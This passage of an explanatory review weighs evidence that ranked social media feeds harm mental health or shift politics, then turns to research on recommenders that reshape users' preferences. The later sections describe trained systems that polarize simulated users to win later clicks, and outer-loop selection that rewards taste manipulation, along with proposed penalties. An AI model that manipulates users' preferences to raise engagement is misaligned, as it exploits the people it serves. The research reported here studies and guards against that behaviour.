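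The deactivation experiments can't detect this kind of loss because they remove one person from a network that others keep using. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin come closer in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), which uses the different dates at which Facebook reached American colleges. When it arrived at a college, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD compared with colleges that didn't have it yet. But most of this happened before Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006. The researchers suspect that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others, which doesn't require a recommender system. Some of the harm that critics attribute to algorithms may therefore occur without any AI optimizing the product.

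### Teenagers, and what an average can hide

All of the experiments above recruited adults, but the public debate is mostly about children. The evidence on children is largely correlational, and Stray and colleagues describe the findings on adolescent well-being as mixed.

In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents. Those who used digital technology more tended to report lower well-being, but use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06 in size. In one of the surveys, wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with well-being. Inaccurate reports of screen time probably make the correlation look weaker than it is. Even a much stronger correlation wouldn't show that technology use lowers well-being, because unhappy teenagers may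 turn to their phones, and a difficult home life or poor sleep could cause both the unhappiness and the phone use.

A small average effect is also compatible with serious harm to some people. If leaving Facebook improved everyone's mood by 0.06 standard deviations, hardly anyone would notice. But the average would be the same if 6% of people improved by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't change. On a service with 100 million users, the product would then be seriously harming six million people.

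There is tentative evidence of such differences. In the large deactivation study, women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect, and people over 35 for most of the Facebook effect. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and comparing enough subgroups will turn up some differences by chance. For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Ine Beyens and colleagues followed 63 Dutch teenagers for a week. After browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. The study shows that browsing can make some people feel better and others worse, but the 10% is about six teenagers, too few to estimate how many people the apps harm.

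The experiments may leave out the people most at risk. The 2018 study excluded everyone who wanted $102 or more to quit, and some of them may have the least control over their use.

Asking users what they want doesn't always protect this group either. Stray and colleagues consider a user who seems to have an eating disorder and asks for dieting videos. If research shows that such videos are bad for people like her, the platform has to decide whether it may, or even must, override her request. A system that maximizes engagement will show her the videos because she will watch them, even if nobody has considered whether it should.

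### What the American cases decided

A trial can examine harm to one person that an average across users would hide. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge let the verdict stand in June. The jury awarded $6 million, and both companies have appealed, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

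In Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), a campaigner celebrated the end of social media companies' "free rein to addict and harm children". Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that experts keep calling the verdicts' scientific premise wrong, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects.

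The jury decided a question of cause, but only for one woman. As in other civil cases, it judged what was more likely than not, using evidence about her life. The verdict doesn't show how many other users the design has hurt. Because it covers the whole service, it also doesn't show how much of the harm came from the ranking rather than from autoplay or notifications. It is quite possible that the jury was right about her and that the average effect on users is close to zero.

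The states' case against Meta was much bigger but established less. Bansal (2026) explains in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* that 29 states accused the company of illegally collecting children's data, and that four of them were the first to take claims under their own consumer protection laws to trial. The judge was to make the final ruling with advice from a jury, but about a week into the trial, in August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge has approved the deal with the 29 states in her court.

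The settlement ended the trial before anyone ruled on whether Instagram or Facebook damages teenagers' mental health. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or to keep its chief executive off the witness stand. The $17 billion settlement is also only about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

The terms of Meta's settlement with the states may be more informative than the payment. Meta will put a hard cap on children's daily time, stop push notifications during weekday school hours and limit features such as "like" counts, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). Researchers could compare teenagers' sleep and mood before and after these changes, although they'll struggle to tell which change had which effect if Meta introduces them all together.

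Ortutay traces the states' investigation back to newspaper reports that began in 2021. If the harm is real, agreeing on a remedy took nearly five years after those reports, even though the company can change its ranking software in minutes. Thousands of other cases are pending. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* reports that a Los Angeles court began choosing jurors in late October for another trial, against Meta and Snap, the company behind Snapchat.

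### What the European cases decided

In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act. It objected to the infinite scroll, which keeps "rewarding" users with new videos and may put them on "autopilot". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, and that TikTok calls the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram, with a possible fine of up to $12 billion, according to *EU* (Stanciuc, 2026), a report for the technology site The Next Web.

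Those findings are mostly about the interface. A third, from 6 November 2026, is about the recommender system itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. It says such "rabbit holes" can damage mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults.

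All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can still contest them. The legal test also differs from the one in Los Angeles. The November finding is about whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risks its feed creates. The Commission can therefore win without proving that the feed made any particular teenager ill or measuring how often that happens. That makes the law quicker to apply to a harm that builds up slowly, but a final decision against TikTok still wouldn't show how large the harm is.

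## Do ranked feeds change political attitudes?

A feed could change how its users vote without making them much more or less happy. To test for political effects, researchers have altered the feeds of randomly chosen people for days, weeks or months and then surveyed them about politics. Most of these experiments measure affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's supporters, regardless of any disagreement about policy. People rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and a bigger gap between the two ratings means more polarization.

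Some very large experiments found no effect on political attitudes, while a smaller one found that seven weeks of ranking changed people's opinions about a war. Differences in what each team changed, for whom and for how long explain much of the apparent conflict.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta and outside academics ran several experiments around the 2020 US election. One, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced consenting users' ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months with chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first.

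People spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of uncivil content fell by almost half and the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Yet polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report a three-month experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. In the treated group's feeds, they demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. These sources supplied 36% of what the treated group saw, compared with 54% for the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. Two more experiments in the project also had no detectable effect on polarization.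 One removed reshared posts, and the other removed political advertisements for six weeks (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026).

Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable effect, and they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations (SD) or more. Seven of their eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a large effect of this change over three months, but weaker evidence against an effect of a few hundredths of an SD.

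Critics have also questioned what the experiments compared. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked thousands of internal documents in 2021, argued that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups, which would have filled a chronological feed with problematic posts anyway (Stars and Stripes, 2023). She also said that Meta had by then turned on some of its most aggressive election protections. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a comment on Guess and colleagues' paper, shows that emergency changes to the ranking after the election reduced misinformation in the control group. This finding mostly undermines the idea that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation, and is less informative about attitudes.

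Another problem is that the treated users' friends kept their ranked feeds. If ranking showed a friend an angry post and the friend shared it, the post could still appear in a treated user's chronological feed. Nyhan and colleagues add that their design can't measure the effects of years of earlier Facebook use, although they found no sign that the treatment's effect varied with how long someone had been a member.

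### Switching ranking on

A 2023 experiment on X examined the opposite change, which was possible because users could choose between the ranked feed and the chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

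Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments, one that turned ranking on for some of the chronological users and one that turned it off for some of the ranked users. The rest stayed on their original feed. The table gives the results as percentages.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Stayed ranked | Switched ranking off |
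|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Turning on the ranked feed shifted people's attitudes in a conservative direction on every measure in the table. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

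Switching ranking off had no comparable effect. The estimate on the same index was 0.017 SD, close to zero and, if anything, also in the conservative direction. A small sample doesn't explain the difference, because the "off" comparison had about 3,800 people and the "on" comparison about 1,200.

People in the experiment changed their minds about Ukraine, but it found no effect on party loyalty or affective polarization (dislike of the other party). University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than several weeks to change. Gauthier and colleagues also found signs that the shift came from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views barely affected, but their sample was too small to test this reliably.

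X's ranking system favoured conservative posts in 2023, and an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. The experiment doesn't show whether X's system favoured these posts because of the owner's preferences or because it promotes whatever gets the most replies. Ranking doesn't inherently favour conservative content, so on another platform, or on X in another year, switching to a ranked feed might move people's attitudes to the left or not change them.

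The shift is evidence that a feed's effects can last after someone closes the app. Readers who share the views that became more common may still see no harm in it.

### Why switching it off may not undo it

Gauthier and colleagues propose an explanation for the difference between "on" and "off". They can trace it through several steps because some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds.

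First, ranking changes whose posts people see. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11% in the ranked feeds, while political activists' share rose from about 22% to 27%. Then people start to follow some of the accounts they are shown. Those who switched ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but the experiment had no significant effect on whether they followed liberal accounts or news outlets.

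Finally, those choices also change the chronological feed, which consists of posts from accounts the user follows. After seven weeks of ranking, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Anyone who then turned ranking off would keep seeing posts from those accounts.

This would help explain why the Meta experiment found no effect when it switched ranking off. It may also explain why leaving a platform has sometimes had political effects. In 2018, people who deactivated Facebook scored lower on an index of polarization, though much of the difference came from a question about what news they had seen rather than how they felt about the other party. Deactivation before the 2020 election reduced reported votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers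 had set in advance.

The table fits the explanation well. In seven weeks, people who switched to the ranked feed came to resemble those who had been using it all along. For example, 41% of each group had no positive view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who kept the chronological feed.

Even so, persistence is partly an inference, because nobody in the experiment was randomly assigned to have the ranked feed turned on and then off again, which would test it directly. New follows also seem too few to explain the whole effect. Turning the feed on raised the share of people who followed any conservative account by about 4 percentage points, but it raised the share who had no positive view of Ukraine's president by 7 points. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them, and others may have remembered what they read.

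A bigger worry is that the "on" result rests on the 24% who had chosen the chronological feed, who were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than other users. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to make the two groups alike in these respects. But people who change a default may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as wanting more control over what they read, and they might react differently to the same posts.

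Because ranking was the default, many of the chronological users had probably seen the ranked feed at some point. If a short exposure has a lasting effect, they should already have shown it. Perhaps they left the ranked feed quickly, or it was different from the 2023 version. A cleaner test would randomly assign the first feed of people who had just joined the platform.

### Changing what ranks highly

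Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one is a blunt test because the two differ in many ways at once. The chronological feed has fewer insults but more untrustworthy news, and these effects might cancel out. Other researchers have kept the ranked feed and changed only which posts it favours.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder posts for 1,256 X users as the page loaded, during the summer of 2024. (*Science* published the final paper in 2025.) A language model gave each political post one point for each of eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. Posts with four or more points made up about a tenth of what people saw.

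After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the researchers ran two week-long experiments. In one, they pushed these hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%. Participants then rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group did. In the other, they inserted about 11 hostile posts a day, which raised exposure by 23%, and participants rated the other party 2.5 degrees colder.

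Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-run rise in American polarization. This comparison makes the effect sound more durable than anyone has shown it to be. They gave the final survey the day after the experiment, and the changes in anger and sadness seen during scrolling no longer showed up. Both confidence intervals for the thermometer also come close to zero.

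*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer experiment. Research teams competed to design better ranking systems, and the organisers tested three winning designs and two of their own. Their browser extension changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants included a control group.

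Two of the five rankers moved up posts that a Google classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position. The fourth chose posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

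Together the rankers reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own side. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by similar amounts. So a company might reduce hostility without losing much business. But people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), and the rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

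The polarization result passed the usual 5% test for statistical significance, but it was one of ten outcomes. If none of the ten had changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would pass. The result is more credible because the researchers had planned this test in advance and all five rankers moved polarization in the same direction. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own account of the results, also points out that the effect is close to those of the most similar earlier experiments.

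A feed might affect what people believe about each other even when their own attitudes don't change. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for 2,000 users of Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders supply the ranking. Over eight weeks around the 2024 election, the feed ranked by engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one before the vote, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently. The increase in outrage agrees with the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, which found that ranking by engagement favours anger.

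### What the experiments have in common

| Experiment | What changed | People | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed to chronological | Facebook and Instagram users | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 Facebook users | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, "off" | Ranked feed to chronological | About 3,800 X users | 7 weeks | None detected |
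| Gauthier and colleagues, "on" | Chronological feed to ranked | About 1,200 X users | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative, no change in polarization |
| Piccardi and colleagues, less | 91% fewer hostile posts | 727 X users | 7 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more | 23% more hostile posts | 529 X users | 7 days | Other party 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankers that favour constructive posts or news | 9,386 users of three platforms | Up to 6 months | 0.027 SD less polarization |

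The three changes with no detectable effect all removed something broad from people's existing feeds, while those with a detectable effect either added something or targeted a narrow class of posts. Piccardi and colleagues' two experiments weakly suggest the same imbalance as the X study, because a 23% increase in hostile posts had about as much effect as a 91% decrease, but their margins of error are too wide to be sure.

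If adding harmful content has a bigger effect than removing it, experiments will usually miss the bigger effect, because research ethics discourages adding it. Nyhan and colleagues tested a decrease in like-minded content because an increase might have hurt people, and they warn that the effects may not be symmetrical. A company that trains a feed on engagement doesn't face the same ethics review, and it may increase such content without meaning to.

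### How a small effect grows

None of these effects is large for one person. A standard example of why they might still matter is an experiment that Robert Bond, James Fowler and colleagues ran on Facebook on the day of the 2010 congressional elections, published in 2012 as *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*.

About 60 million American adults saw a message at the top of their feeds encouraging them to vote. It included a link to polling places, a button marked "I Voted" and the faces of up to six friends who had pressed it. About 600,000 others saw the message without the faces, and a similar number saw no message. The researchers checked public voting records for several million of these users and found that the message with friends' faces raised turnout slightly, while the one without faces had no detectable effect.

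Bond and colleagues estimate that the message led directly to 60,000 extra votes, or one for every thousand people who saw it. They attribute another 280,000 to its influence on those people's friends. An experiment with 5,000 people could not have detected the direct effect, because chance alone would typically move the difference in turnout between its two halves by 1.4 percentage points, fourteen times the size of that effect.

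Facebook showed the message to nearly everyone, so it didn't set out to help either party. But if a company sent such a message only to one party's supporters, it could decide a close election through an effect far too small for any voter to notice. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

The same arithmetic applies to attitudes. Suppose people's views on a question follow a bell curve, with half of them on each side of the question. A shift of 0.03 SD would move about 1.2% of them to the other side. On a service with 100 million users, that is 1.2 million people. Unlike the thousand newspaper editors, a single ranking system can push everyone the same way.

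This calculation is easy to misuse. The people who cross the line were already close to it, and their views have hardly changed. The calculation also assumes that an effect measured on volunteers using desktop computers holds for everybody and lasts long enough to matter. But it does show that an effect that is negligible for each person in an experiment can still matter in an election.

### What comparing users can't measure

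Like the deactivation experiments, these studies miss whatever ranking does to everyone, because it affects both of the groups they compare.

Suppose someone's hostility to the other party depends on two things, her own feed and everyone else's:

hostility = a × (her feed is ranked) + b × (share of people with ranked feeds)

The first bracket is 1 or 0, and the second is a fraction between 0 and 1. When researchers switch off ranking for a few thousand users out of two hundred million, the share of users with ranked feeds barely changes, so the difference between the groups is a. If the platform switched off ranking for everyone, hostility would change by a + b. An experiment could correctly find that a is zero even if b is large. But b could also be zero or have the opposite sign.

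Politicians are one reason to expect b to matter. A senator who learns that insults travel further online may start to use them in speeches, where television viewers who have never opened the app hear them too. Some evidence of this comes from leaked documents, reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, in which Facebook's researchers described complaints from European political parties about a 2018 change to the ranking. One Polish party estimated that the change had shifted its messages from half positive and half negative to 80% negative. The party was describing its own behaviour and had a reason to blame Facebook, but no experiment on individual users could have detected such a shift.

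Ranked feeds also affect publishers. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that Facebook's changes made news harder to see. If a local paper loses readers as a result and cuts its staff, people in both arms of an experiment lose the same reporting, as do neighbours who don't use Facebook.

Stray and colleagues argue that these wider effects would make their own rankers more powerful. If a whole platform adopted the rankers, people who became less hostile would share less hostile posts, and journalists and politicians would have a reason to write differently. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't measure it.

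For this reason, some researchers want to go beyond experiments on individuals. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials rest on assumptions that can easily fail when studying social media's effects on a whole society. It recommends combining trials with observational evidence, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) analyses the debate as a network and finds that a chronological feed makes it less segregated, even though the X experiment found no change in individuals' polarisation. But this kind of analysis depends on assumptions about how people respond, which random assignment largely avoids.

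Other evidence also counts against a very large b. Affective polarization in the United States has been growing since the late 1970s, long before social media, and many other rich countries show no similar trend. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012 polarization grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Ranked feeds were new or absent for most of that period, so they can't have started the polarization, though they may have added to it since.

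### Myanmar

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, where there are many news sources and Meta watches elections closely. The worst harm that people attribute to a feed happened in a very different setting.

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began attacks that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful tool for spreading hatred in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The *New York Times* reported that year that military personnel had secretly run popular pages and used them to turn people against the Rohingya. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

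The evidence consists of the posts themselves, witness testimony and the company's own statements. It is good evidence that people used Facebook to spread incitement on a huge scale. It is harder to tell whether *ranking* made the violence worse, since the army could also have run its pages on a chronological feed.

Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Meta's systems actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya, drawing on interviews and leaked documents. According to one of those documents, more than 70% of the views of a video of U Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim speeches, came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had just watched something else. This is direct evidence that a recommender spread such material. But the document dates from 2020, three years after the attacks on the Rohingya, and the viewing figures don't establish that the video led to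 violence.

Nobody has estimated how many people would have died or fled if Facebook had ordered its posts by time. Myanmar's army drove out around 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed, so it could carry out mass expulsions without a recommender system. But if ranking contributed even 1% to violence on this scale, that would still be a grave harm.

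Research from Germany comes closer to showing cause. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when refugees were in the news, attacks on them rose more in places where more people used Facebook. Local internet outages weakened this connection, which makes it harder to attribute to hostile places simply having more Facebook users. But an outage cuts off all of Facebook, as deactivation does, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of ranking either.

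Myanmar matters to the low-stakes argument mainly as a test of how quickly a company notices and corrects harm. Researchers and local groups had warned Facebook about hate speech there for several years before the attacks. Facebook removed the army commander's account in August 2018, a year after the attacks began.

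## Can a recommender change what people want?

A feed can raise engagement by getting better at finding what a user already likes, or by changing what she likes into something easier to supply. The second is called preference shaping. If it happens on a large scale, Christiano's argument fails, because it depends on people's feedback being independent of the system they are judging.

### Fifty clicks or seventy-five

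Suppose a woman likes long film reviews. Each time an app shows her one, it gets 0.5 clicks on average. Celebrity gossip gets only 0.3 clicks at first, but after ten rounds of gossip her taste shifts, and from then on it gets 0.8. Over 100 rounds, the totals are:

- Film reviews throughout: 100 × 0.5 = 50 clicks
- Gossip throughout: 10 × 0.3 + 90 × 0.8 = 75 clicks

A system that maximizes clicks over all 100 rounds will show her gossip. Planning 17 rounds ahead is enough, because that is when gossip overtakes film reviews. If she opens the app three times a day, 17 rounds take less than a week.

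A system that maximizes only the next click would pick film reviews, since 0.5 is more than 0.3. It can still change her taste by accident. Engineers often have a recommender show some items at random to collect data, and if she happens to get ten rounds of gossip that way, gossip becomes the best choice for the next click too.

Neither total shows whether she is better off, because both would be the same if we replaced the gossip with jazz, or with a language course that becomes fun once she knows the basics.

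Making every recommender short-sighted causes problems of its own. As Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, clickbait gets clicks immediately but erodes the user's trust later. A system that optimizes only one step ahead keeps serving it, while a system that optimizes further ahead has an incentive to stop. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon discourages some kinds of influence but encourages others.

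### Short-sighted systems that act as if they planned ahead

Engineers may also believe that a system is short-sighted when it isn't. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies programs that can improve their scores by changing the data they will receive, for instance by changing their users' interests or driving some users away. A program has an incentive to change its data whenever doing so would raise its score. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive "hidden" if the program would not learn to act on it, however long it trained.

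In one of their tests, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A program that learns only from its immediate reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but large populations often ended up cooperating. Copies that had cooperated in earlier rounds were earning higher rewards by the time the outer loop compared scores, so it kept them.

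Krueger and colleagues found something similar in a simulated news site. There, showing users an article always increases their interest in its topic, and users who dislike the top article come back less often. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Because the drift was built into the simulation, the experiment shows only that the outer loop increased it. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that weak recommenders can't exploit the opportunity to change users' interests.

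They also tried moving each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not on the news site.

Companies also optimize recommenders from the outside, by repeatedly retraining and tuning them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that this process could favour long-term manipulation even when each model optimizes a short-term metric. If engineers run an A/B test for a month and keep the version that brings the most visits, they select for whatever raised visits, which may include a change in users' tastes. The effect depends on how long the tests run, since a one-week test can't select for a change that takes a month to raise visits.

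### A recommender that polarizes its users

Other researchers have tested systems designed to plan ahead. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as changing users' opinions through recommendations to get more engagement later.

They give a precise test for whether a trained system does this. The test compares the system with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations don't affect what users later prefer. If the two would recommend different things in at least one situation, the original system is exploiting its influence on users.

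Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. They assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click articles from their own side. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run reward of each action.

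The recommender learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed what kind of user it was serving. Then it showed mostly right-wing articles, although few of them got clicks. In the second half, it went back to left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user's preferences didn't respond to recommendations, and the recommender served that user's existing taste. Language models trained on user feedback have also learned to single out susceptible users.

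A much simpler recommender, which picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most-clicked one, earned about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because Q-learning repeatedly learned the polarizing strategy even though a similar reward was available without it. But the result also suggests that a company could avoid such a strategy without losing much engagement, at least in a simulation this simple.

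Real users may not react as the simulated ones do. In some studies, exposure to opposing views polarized people, but Nyhan and colleagues detected no change in polarization when they showed Facebook users less content from like-minded sources.

### Estimating and penalizing the shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for a company to find out whether a recommender might change its users' tastes before releasing it.

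First, the company trains a model on past sessions to infer what users want at each moment and predict what they will choose next. It then simulates how those users' tastes would develop under the new recommender and compares the result with changes it considers safe. One possible safe baseline is how tastes would develop if the app recommended items at random, which the researchers call "natural" preference shifts. The company can also train the recommender to keep changes in users' tastes close to such baselines.

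They tested this on simulated users who drift towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. The table shows the total value of the items each recommender got users to choose, judged by three sets of tastes.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Maximizes the next choice | Plans ahead | Plans ahead with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
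| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first row shows what a company would see as engagement, and the recommender that plans ahead without a penalty clearly does best by that measure. But its users got nothing of value by the standard of their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also moved people away from their original tastes, though less far.

With the penalty, the planning system served the users' original tastes much better. Engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalized planner, a drop that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but few companies would accept voluntarily. It was only about 8% lower than with the short-sighted system, which is closer to how recommenders have traditionally worked.

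The method still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on simulated users whose behaviour it had learned from past choices. But they deliberately designed the simulation so that a planning system would act on its incentive to shift tastes, and they say that not all real settings will be like this. They also had to assume a rule connecting what people want to what they choose. A random feed is also an odd standard for what is natural, since people don't form their tastes by watching videos picked at random.

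### Whose preferences should count?

Penalizing a recommender for changing what people want can also prevent good changes. Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should maximize if it knows exactly how its actions will change someone's preferences.

In their notation, θ (theta) stands for everything about a person that affects how she judges what the system does, such as her beliefs, moods and tastes. R_θ is the value she places on an outcome when she is in that state. Most recommenders that plan ahead maximize the sum

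R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + R_θ₃ + …

in which the person judges each round by the preferences she has at that moment. This seems respectful, because the person living through a moment is the one who judges it.

The problem is that the system can also change the preferences used to score it. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them the first time, so the system scores −100, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later round scores +100. Over H rounds the total is 100 × (H − 2), compared with zero for leaving him alone, so converting Bob scores higher if there are at least three rounds. This is similar to the gossip example, except that Bob's original self would be horrified by the change.

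Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each.

| Objective | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Final preferences | Earlier objections count for nothing, so any influence that ends in approval is allowed |
| Initial preferences | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
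| Preferences people would have had without the system | It can't help people improve on the way they would have developed anyway |
| Preferences at each moment, with a ban on changing them | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The next moment only | It may serve clickbait, and it is less capable |
| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
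| Only what every version of the person prefers to inaction | Often the only such option is inaction |

Sticking to people's initial preferences can go wrong in more than one way, even though it looks cautious. The system can prevent those preferences from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he likes, it will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to doubt. The system can also keep serving a preference the person no longer has. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be miserable as one. The system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there long after he has come to hate it.

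The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows the system to change a person only if every version of that person it could bring about would prefer the result to having no system at all. No action passes this test for Bob. Carroll and colleagues say that if nothing passes, it may be worth asking whether to build the system.

These examples are small and artificial. They show that each objective can fail, not that it would fail in most real decisions. Recommending a song is rarely like converting Bob, because the earlier and later versions of a listener would usually both be happy with it, or at least not mind. The researchers also point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. So the result is a problem for anyone who wants a single formula for all products, but less so for a company willing to judge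 each one separately.

### Evidence from ratings and prices

All of these systems served simulated users. Experiments with people show that what a recommender displays can affect how much they say they like something and what they will pay for it.

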